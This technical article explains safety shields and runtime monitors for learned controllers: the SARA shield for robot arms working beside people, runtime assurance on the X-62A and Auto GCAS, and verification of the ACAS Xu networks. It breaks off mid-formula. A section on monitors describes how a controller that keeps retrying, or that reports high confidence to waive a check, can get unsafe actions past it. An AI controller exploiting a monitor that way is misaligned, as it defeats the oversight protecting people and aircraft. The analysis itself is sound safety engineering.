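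The energy of a moving arm is E = ½mv². The mass m is the reflected mass, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point and in the direction of contact. In one of the Munich tests it was 4.26 kilograms. At 0.25 metres per second the arm therefore carries

½ × 4.26 × 0.25² ≈ 0.13 joules.

That is about a quarter of the blunt-contact limit for a hand, but more than six times the limit for a hand clamped under an edge. The arm would have to slow to just under 0.1 metres per second to meet the edge limit. In free contact, it could strike the same hand with the same edge at 0.42 metres per second.

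### One control cycle

On the real arm, SARA shield repeats its check about 167 times a second, or once every 6 milliseconds. Each cycle has five steps.

1. The shield converts the policy's latest action into a goal and plans a movement towards it that lasts one time step.
2. It appends a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest along the same path.
3. It computes all the space that the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy until the arm is at rest.
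4. Where the two could meet, it works out whether clamping is possible and compares the arm's energy with the matching limit.
5. If every check succeeds, the arm makes the movement. If any check fails, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The third step is reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could enter within a given time under stated assumptions (the reachable set). This set is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the shield uses a larger one that is certain to contain it. The shield may therefore stop the arm unnecessarily, but it does not miss a possible contact.

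The shield represents each body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, that grows in every direction at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, and the tracking data are 0.02 seconds old and accurate to 1 centimetre. The capsule around a hand then grows by 1.6 × 0.32 + 0.01, or about 0.52 metres. The arm's capsules stay small because its path is known in advance.

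Clamping requires a second surface, such as the table, a wall or another link of the arm. The shield rules out clamping if the person cannot reach that surface, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because one end of a rotating link can move away from the table while the other comes down. If two hands could be trapped together, the shield adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their limits.

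For the energy check, the shield adds up the kinetic energy of all the links that contribute to the contact, whatever direction they move in, so it doesn't have to predict the angle at which the arm will meet the person. An earlier version of the shield was much more cautious and slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact, according to *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots beside people.

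### Why one safe cycle leads to the next

The argument that the arm stays safe indefinitely is a proof by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as a safe state. Suppose it starts a cycle with a verified braking manoeuvre. If the new trajectory passes the check, the arm takes one step along it, and the same check has already approved the braking manoeuvre that follows. If the new trajectory fails, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre it already had. In both cases the next cycle also starts with a verified way to stop, and so does every cycle after it.

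The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it still holds after retraining, and a bad policy only makes the arm stop often.

The shield requires a machine that can safely stand still. Thumm and colleagues want to extend it to humanoid robots, which may fall over if they freeze in mid-step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride.

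Even a stationary arm can keep someone pinned. SARA shield limits the energy of the initial impact and relies on a separate reaction to deal with sustained clamping. In the experiments, a force sensor at the gripper triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds.

### Performance beside a person

To compare methods fairly, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling a robot module, for three minutes each. The arm stood still during the recordings. The team then simulated how far it would have moved along a pick-and-place path under eight methods, including no protection. The table gives the results for a blunt gripper. The last column shows whether the team considers the method provably safe under its assumptions.

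| Method | Share of the unprotected movement completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | no |
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | no |
| Limit speed by reflected mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% | no |
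| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | yes |

SARA shield reached 92.5 per cent with sharp tools, because most of the possible contacts were free contacts. The 1.17-metre baseline was, if anything, lenient. Svarny and colleagues calculated that distance from the arm's moving parts, and added the arm's 0.8-metre reach when they measured from the base.

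It is hard to explain why distinguishing clamping from free contact raised the blunt gripper's figure from 82.3 to 92.6 per cent, since the blunt limits are the same for both kinds of contact. Even without the distinction, the figure was well above the 59.2 per cent for stopping before contact.

People may behave differently when the arm beside them is moving, so the team also ran a real arm, a Schunk LWA 4P, with the tool set to the edge type. SARA shield achieved 93.7 per cent of unshielded performance, compared with 55.9 per cent for stopping at the last possible moment. Unshielded performance was again simulated, because running an unshielded arm beside a person would have been dangerous. The results were close to those of the first experiment, which suggests that people's awareness of the arm made little difference, at least in these tasks.

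The gain in a factory depends on how much of the work happens close to the arm. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, also combined the two industrial methods, using a camera to locate the person. They cut the cycle time of a screwing task by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment.

### Measured forces and energies

To test clamping, the team drove the arm into a certified measuring device from Pilz that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. Since no ISO standard sets force limits for sharp contact, they converted their energy limits to forces with the ISO formula F = √(2KT), where K is the stiffness of the body part and T is the energy. For a chest with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the blunt limit of 1.6 joules becomes 283 newtons, and the edge limit of 0.02 joules becomes 32 newtons. They tested four tool shapes on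 five body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

To test free contact, the team had the arm strike pendulums of about 1 to 6 kilograms, using five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules. They used the height of each pendulum's swing to calculate the energy it had received, which never exceeded the limit. In the faster collisions it was far lower, and they suspect this is because the impact was less elastic than they had assumed.

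The pendulum's swing shows only the energy it received. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms passes only about two-thirds of its energy to a 1.1-kilogram pendulum. The test is therefore good evidence of the energy a free arm or hand would receive, but weaker evidence of the energy the robot was carrying. In both tests the team gave the shield the position of the supposed body part, so neither tested the tracking of people.

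Another group has used the same limits to assess a learned robot in production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) calculates a peak energy of 0.295 joules for its robot, below the 0.49 joules allowed for a hand and the higher limits for arms and torso. That energy would exceed the 0.11 joules allowed for the face, but the analysis excludes contact with the face because the robot works below 1.2 metres, under average head height. This is reasonable for someone standing, but less so for someone bending to pick up a dropped part.

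### When an assumption fails

The proof covers only situations that match its assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| No body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | A hand can leave its calculated region and meet the arm before it has slowed |
| Sensors locate the person within a known error and delay | The shield checks the wrong space, and ignores anyone the sensors miss |
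| The arm follows its planned path, including braking, within a known error | The arm can leave its calculated region or hit with more energy than the shield checked |
| The person does not actively move into a harmful contact | The impact also includes the person's speed |
| The model contains every fixed surface that could trap someone | The shield mistakes clamping for free contact and may allow a wedge to strike a hand with 40 times the proper energy |
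| The limits match the tool's shape and real human skin | A contact within the limits can still injure |

The assumption that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second is the easiest to break, because that is only a walking speed. For distances under half a metre, Bricher and Müller assume a hand speed of 2 metres per second. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand moving at that speed can end up to 12 centimetres outside the region that SARA shield calculated. Setting a higher speed in the software would fix this, but the arm would slow down more often.

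A person walking into the arm can add more to the impact energy than the arm's own motion does. Suppose a 0.6-kilogram hand moves at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that approaches at 0.25 metres per second. The reduced mass is 0.53 kilograms and the closing speed is 1.85 metres per second, so the impact energy is about 0.9 joules. This exceeds the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact with a hand, although the arm alone carried only 0.13 joules.

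The experiments used a motion-tracking system, which suits a laboratory better than a factory. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replace it with ordinary cameras and two neural networks, one that finds the person's joints in the images and one that predicts where they will move next. They draw a sphere around each predicted joint and size it by conformal prediction. This statistical method uses the errors on a separate set of recordings to choose a margin that should contain the true position with a given probability, here 99.99 per cent. The typical region was 7.6 times smaller than one that allows for movement at 2 metres per second in any direction.

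To estimate how often this would fail dangerously, the team took the predictions that had missed and replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. Four of the replays led to a contact that the shield had approved. The team calculates from this, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that there would be at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is just inside the band for PL d. The simpler 2-metres-per-second rule did about six times better on the same test.

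The figure is based on test movements from one person in a public dataset, and the team removed any that were faster than 2 metres per second. It applies to a person who spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. The team calls it "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, because the system has a single channel and no redundant hardware. The cameras make the shield more practical, but they also make a learned component part of the safety function.

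### The dispute over 0.25 metres per second

ISO 10218 also offers a simpler form of power and force limiting, a reduced-speed mode in which any contact is considered safe while the arm moves slower than 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues, who worked from the final draft of the 2025 edition, object that this does not protect people from sharp tools or heavy robots.

The energy formula supports them. At that speed, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms exceeds all three of their limits for sharp shapes that clamp a hand. An arm with a blunt tool reaches the hand limit of 0.49 joules at a reflected mass of about 16 kilograms. They also criticise the standard for estimating the moving mass as half the robot's total mass, citing measurements by Kirschner and colleagues that contradict this.

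The published standard addresses part of the criticism. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires the company that installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures. It also calls for features such as rounded edges, larger contact areas and soft surfaces, and for a separate assessment of contact with the head and face. To comply, an installer therefore cannot rely on low speed alone.

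The objection still stands for sharp tools, since a blade or a screwdriver often cannot be rounded or padded. Measuring a learned arm's contact forces has the same weakness as measuring its stopping times. Hartmann and colleagues note that installers choose the critical points from experience, and a policy may bring the arm into contact somewhere else.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of contact limits, concludes that the ISO formula may underestimate the risk in clamping, above all for the neck, hands and arms. The formula uses the reduced mass, which assumes the body part can move when hit. For a 0.6-kilogram hand and a 4.26-kilogram robot arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, the formula gives a transferred energy of 0.016 joules. If the hand cannot move, it may have to absorb all 0.13 joules of the robot arm's kinetic energy, about eight times as much.

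### Predicting the person's movement

The usual rule for stopping before contact assumes a person is walking straight at the arm at a constant speed, even when they are slowing down or turning away. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the separation from the person's measured speed and acceleration.

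Their controller imagines that the arm starts an emergency stop now. The arm keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate, while the person continues with the same acceleration. The controller finds the smallest distance between them during the stop, d_min, and permits only commands that keep

h = d_min − C

from falling below zero, where C is a minimum distance of 0.25 metres. The quantity h is a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative inside the safe set.

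Suppose a person is 1.2 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second, but slowing by 2 metres per second every second. The arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, with the reaction time and braking rate from the speed table above. If the arm braked to a stop, the person would come about 0.25 metres closer in that time and the arm about 0.35, leaving 0.6 metres between them. The new rule therefore lets the arm keep its speed, while the usual one would slow it to about 0.75 metres per second.

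In simulations of 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements, the arm completed 41 laps of its task under the usual rule and 789 under the new one. A third controller, which let the arm swerve freely, completed 994 laps but reached only 63 per cent of the points on its path. The gain from 41 to 789 laps did not come from the acceleration data alone, because the new controller could also steer the arm slightly off its path, which the usual one could not do.

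The new rule also protects less than a limit of 1.6 metres per second, which covers everyone who moves more slowly than that, whatever they do next. Because the new rule forecasts from current acceleration, it covers only people who carry on as they were, apart from small deviations that the 0.25-metre margin absorbs. In a test with a real arm and a live person, h sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would reduce the speed gain.

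Their solver also failed to find a command within the allowed 2 milliseconds in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour. When that happens, the arm repeats its previous command. SARA shield is more cautious. If a check fails, the arm follows a braking manoeuvre the shield has already verified.

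## Backup controllers for aircraft flown by learned pilots

A robot arm is usually safe once it stops, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup controller must carry out a manoeuvre, such as pulling out of a dive. It needs enough height and time to finish it. The US military had to plan for this when it let learned controllers fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses for research.

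### What the learned pilots controlled

The best-known flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Four developers supplied learned controllers, which the military calls agents, to fly dogfights (close-range air combat) against simulated opponents. A safety pilot was on board, ready to take over. DARPA reported no major problems. It found some differences from the simulations but did not describe them.

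The agents had taught themselves to fight in "billions" of simulations, where they consistently beat human pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the developers had to add one before the agents flew a real aircraft.

The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes the ACE video, in which a Lockheed Martin engineer explains that the agents sent commands to the aircraft as if to a simulated model of it. Neither the video nor the article lists the commands, but two technical papers on the X-62A suggest what they were. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the commands set the roll rate and the load factor, which is the acceleration the pilot feels in multiples of gravity (g). The aircraft's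 own software turned these commands into movements of the control surfaces. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning also set the throttle, but only in simulation.

In September 2023 an agent fought a crewed F-16 in the air for the first time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

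### The limits around the agents

The X-62A has long had a system of "safety trips" for testing experimental controls. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip things still look as if they are going wrong at first, then slowly improve. The school left this system unchanged when it installed the learned agents, and Gray rated every test as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

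The War Zone describes the safety trips as part of the agents, while The Air Current describes them as a separate system. This matters because a limit inside the learned software might change whenever the software does. The Air Current's account is more convincing because it comes from an interview with a safety pilot on the programme and dates the system to the late 1990s. Kohler also states that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently.

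The test team added procedural limits. The criteria for breaking off a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet (about 3,050 metres), according to *Autonomy for the World*, a page by Shield AI, one of the developers. In a separate series of tests, agents tried to dodge simulated missiles. The crew took over once an agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters, according to Aerospace America.

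There is little public evidence on how well all this worked. The Air Force classified the outcome of the first dogfights. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they never had to take control in the 21 flights beforehand. Neither report covers how often the automatic trips intervened or which limits the agents approached. The accounts also disagree on details. Kohler's total of 21 flights seems to include the dogfights, and the magazine gives the speed as Mach 2.

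Even 21 flights without a takeover would be weak evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence they are compatible with a takeover being needed on up to 13 per cent of flights. The War Zone also reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so no single version flew all 21.

More recent reports have the same gap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. A parallel campaign in April 2026 tested rules meant to keep an agent within limits set by the user, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for those rules.

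### The Simplex architecture

The safety trips are an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches an untrusted controller and hands control to a trusted one before recovery becomes impossible. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control systems while they are running.

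Simplex has four parts: an untrusted controller that performs the task, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have checked, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. The fallback does not have to perform the task well. For example, an aircraft's fallback may be useless in a dogfight, provided it can return the aircraft to steady flight.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the same structure, with a human as the untrusted controller. Public documents describe it in much more detail than they describe the X-62A's safety trips.

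| Part | X-62A with an agent | F-16 with Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Learned agent | Human pilot |
| Monitor | Checks more than 200 limits | Compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain |
| Fallback | Stabilises the aircraft, then the safety pilot flies | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g |
| When it takes over | The aircraft approaches a limit | The recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer |

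### How much height a recovery needs

Like the arm on the rail, the aircraft has to stay in a recoverable state, one from which the backup controller can bring it to safety without breaking a limit on the way. An aircraft can be within its limits now and still not be in a recoverable state.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The fallback takes 0.5 seconds to take effect, and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 40 metres per second squared. The aircraft loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres during the delay and 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 metres while the descent slows to zero. It therefore needs 175 metres, plus a margin m for errors. At any rate of descent v, the recoverable states are those with a height of at least

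0.5v + v²/80 + m.

| Rate of descent | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Height needed, without margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 25 m | 31 m | 56 m |
| 100 m/s | 50 m | 125 m | 175 m |
| 200 m/s | 100 m | 500 m | 600 m |
| 300 m/s | 150 m | 1,125 m | 1,275 m |

The upward acceleration in the example is close to that of Auto GCAS. Gravity offsets about 1 g of its 5 g pull, leaving roughly 39 metres per second squared near level flight. In a steep dive, the lift points partly forwards, so the real recovery starts more slowly.

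Without a margin, small errors are fatal. If the monitor switches 0.2 seconds late, the aircraft loses another 20 metres before the pull-up and hits the ground while descending at 40 metres per second. If the switch is on time but the aircraft accelerates upward at only 30 metres per second squared, it hits the ground at 50 metres per second.

Part of the margin must cover the time between checks. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the learned controller can push the nose down hard enough to accelerate the descent at 20 metres per second squared. By the next check, the aircraft may have dropped 10 metres and be descending at 102 metres per second, and recovery from that speed takes 181 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at about 191 metres rather than 175. In general, it may let a command through only if the aircraft will still be recoverable at the next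 check.

The height formula works because the example has only two variables. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that for a real aircraft, engineers often cannot calculate every recoverable state in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the aircraft's current state. That state is recoverable if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state where the aircraft can stay indefinitely, such as a level circle at a safe height. This takes less advance calculation, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

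### Saves by automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it combines the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The system takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear it.

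Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) above the ground. Popular Science reports two similar cases in Nevada, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet.

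Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots in 11 aircraft, perhaps because it used an earlier date. These saves are good evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died. But we can't calculate a failure rate without also knowing how often the system engaged too late or not at all. AFRL states that flying into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these, but AFRL developed the system and so is not an independent source.

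The record also provides no direct evidence about learned controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It monitors a trained human pilot, who wants to avoid the ground and rarely needs rescuing.

### False alarms and handing back control

A larger margin protects against late switching but causes more false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, much as factory workers disable interlocks that get in their way.

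To find out what counts as too early, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery is too early if the aircraft could have waited more than 1.5 seconds longer and still missed the ground. In the example above, 1.5 seconds is another 150 metres, so the monitor could switch anywhere between 175 and 325 metres. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses a stricter definition that requires the recovery to use the strongest permitted pull and only just touch the edge of the forbidden zone.

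Sometimes the fallback would be dangerous. Auto GCAS must not engage during landing or aerial refuelling, at too low an airspeed, or when a system it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. These exceptions prevent accidents, but the aircraft is without Auto GCAS protection whenever one applies.

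The switching rule must also specify when the fallback returns control. In an unlatched design, the untrusted controller resumes as soon as the monitor's condition clears. A learned controller that still commands a dive may then dive again, and control can switch back and forth repeatedly. A latched design keeps the fallback in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a completed manoeuvre or a human's approval. Auto GCAS latches briefly, until the aircraft is on a clear course. That suits a pilot who has woken up or noticed the ground, but a learned controller may make the same mistake again. On the X-62A, a safety trip hands control to a person instead.

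Singletary and colleagues avoid abrupt switching by blending the two controllers' commands. Their system, Guardrails, also simulates a fallback, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how close it would come to breaking a limit. It then gives the fallback a share of the control equal to

λ = e^(−βh),

where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the fallback takes over. With h in metres and β at 0.01, the fallback has 37 per cent of the control at a margin of 100 metres, 61 per cent at 50 metres and all of it at zero.

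The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024 with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. They report success in all 14 tests, which covered altitude, load factor and a boundary on the map. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft did not follow the commands exactly. The mathematical guarantee treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind, so the flights were a useful check on that model. Because a human flew the aircraft, the tests did not show how a learned pilot would behave under the same system.

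### Does the guarantee survive a new controller?

Hobbs and colleagues claim that the guarantee from runtime assurance survives retraining, as it does for SARA shield. The X-62A shows why this is attractive. AFRL reports that engineers switched agents in minutes during the December 2022 tests. They could also update an agent and fly it again within hours, and an official credited the safety trips for this.

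The argument is sound if the monitor, the fallback and the aircraft work exactly as assumed. In the worked example, it makes no difference why the aircraft is diving. But a real fallback sometimes fails, and a new controller can change how often the aircraft needs it. Suppose the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. If the controller makes the aircraft need the fallback once every 1,000 hours, the aircraft will crash about once in a million hours. If a retrained controller makes it need the same fallback every hour, it will crash about once in 1,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

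The guarantee covers only the limits that the monitor checks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty instructions, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44 per cent of their missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also checked the mission rules raised this to 73 per cent. Similarly, a learned pilot could stay well above the ground but fly out of its test area if the monitor did not check the area's boundary.

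### When a controller can keep trying

A new controller may also use the monitor differently. Some learned planners propose several actions and carry out the first that passes the monitor's check, or try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues show that repeated attempts can undermine a check that looks reliable.

Suppose the check wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe actions, and the controller proposes ten unsafe actions in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

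1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If a check has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving any unsafe action, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40 per cent for ten unsafe proposals and 92 per cent for 50. The controller does not have to be hostile for this to happen, since trying a variety of actions is enough. If the check instead makes the same mistake on all ten actions, the chance remains 5 per cent. In the worst case, where no two errors ever occur together, it is 50 per cent.

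The monitor can fix this by certifying the whole set of allowed actions at once, rather than testing each proposal separately. It works out which actions are safe and limits the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. For the diving aircraft, it might calculate the weakest pull-up that still avoids the ground and allow anything stronger, up to the airframe's limit. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this set contains an unsafe action, the chance that one gets through is at most 5 per cent, however many proposals the controller makes.

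Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee a limit on admitting unsafe actions for every possible controller. It is necessary because, without it, some controller could always choose the unsafe action in the set. The controller must also have no way to bypass the check. For example, waiving the check when the controller reports high confidence would defeat it, because a bad controller could always report high confidence.

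A 5 per cent risk per decision would still be far too high for an aircraft, because the risks add up over a flight. The proposed solution is to limit the role of chance to estimating the aircraft's state. The monitor keeps a range of heights and speeds that should contain the true values throughout the flight, with a stated probability. It then uses a calculation with no random element to allow only actions that are safe for every state in the range. The total risk is at most the chance that the range is wrong plus the chance that the fallback or the engineers' model fails. The figure for fallback or model failure has to hold for every controller, including one that constantly triggers the fallback.

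Imprecise sensors can therefore cause unnecessary recoveries. If the aircraft descending at 100 metres per second measures its height as 190 metres, with an error of up to 20 metres, it may be at 170. The monitor must start the recovery, even though the aircraft could safely continue if it were actually at 190.

### What the monitor cannot observe

Better calculation cannot remove all uncertainty. Suppose a new radio mast stands on a hill but is missing from the terrain map. A monitor that relies on GPS and the map receives the same inputs whether or not the mast is there, so if it allows a low pass over the empty hill, it will also allow one that hits the mast.

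Wan and colleagues express this limit as

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the largest acceptable chance of allowing an unsafe action when the mast is there, and β is the chance of refusing a low pass when there is no mast. The term δ measures how well the monitor's observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With δ at 0 and α at 0.05, the monitor must refuse at least 95 per cent of harmless low passes. If a better sensor raises δ to 0.5, the minimum falls to 45 per cent. This limit applies to any rule for accepting actions.

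Designers can still make the flight safe by ruling out the dangerous case in advance, by allowing only actions that are safe in both cases, or by handing over to the fallback. The X-62A tests took the first approach by setting a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, where a mast missing from the aircraft's data poses no danger. However, this limit means that the agents don't learn to fly low and the tests don't show whether they could do so safely.

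A collision with another aircraft is harder to rule out in advance. In the hazard analysis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), engineers planning a two-aircraft formation test kept extra distance between the aircraft so that a safety pilot in either could recover if the automatic protection failed. A safety pilot is a useful second layer of protection because pilots can see the other aircraft without the monitor's sensors, but they may have too little time to react at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour.

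### Certification of learned pilots

Hobbs and colleagues give the permitted probability of a failure that could destroy a commercial aircraft as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. This is ten times stricter than the lower end of PL e for machinery. Showing this by flight testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying. The testing would have to start again after any change to the learned controller.

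The main practical case for runtime assurance is that engineers can apply the strict standard to a small monitor and fallback controller instead of a large network. Hobbs and colleagues call runtime assurance a near-term path to certification. In 2017, ASTM International first published F3269, a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound complex functions in aircraft. It describes an architecture and does not certify any particular learned controller.

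Standards for the learned component have developed more slowly. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE began joint work on machine learning in aircraft in 2019. In 2024 James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in the video quoted by The War Zone that neither civil nor military aviation had a pathway to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. The X-62A's flights did not need one, because the safety trips and the crew protected the aircraft from the uncertified software. Prince's *The AI Test Force* quotes Valpiani describing the X-62A as the only platform where engineers could test such immature software without putting the crew at real risk. DefenseScoop shows a crew leaving for one of the April 2026 flights, so people were still part of the protection.

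An aircraft without a crew would have no pilot as the last layer of protection, so its automatic fallback would have to handle whatever happened after a trip. The other way to reduce reliance on a pilot is to prove limits on the network's own outputs. Researchers have attempted this for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

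## Proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, it advises its own aircraft to turn left or right, or reports that the way is clear. Its designers calculated the best advice for millions of situations and stored the results in a table, which was too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table. These networks became a standard test for neural-network verification, which develops proofs about what a trained network can output.

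### From one table to 45 networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table that scores five advisories based on seven quantities. The advisories are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
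| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft |
| τ | Seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The table covers 120 million combinations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers thinned it by a factor of 180. The team was aiming for less than 120 megabytes so that it would fit on older certified hardware. A single network with about 600,000 parameters approximated the table in 2.4 megabytes, but took 50 times as long to produce an answer. The team recovered the lost speed by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, so only one has to run for each situation.

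In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an early prototype of these 45 networks. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the lowest score marks the best advisory. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

The compression had little effect on simulated performance. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues had a near-collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. This difference is too small to show that the networks are safer. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent for the table.

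A table is easier to check than a network. Between grid points, a table-based system uses the scores of the nearest point, so an engineer can in principle inspect every answer it can give. A network calculates new scores for every point in between, and simulations test only some of those points. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a branching series of yes-or-no tests instead of using a network.

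### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Each gives a range of inputs and a condition that the scores must meet. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input range is

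1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and the condition on the scores y is

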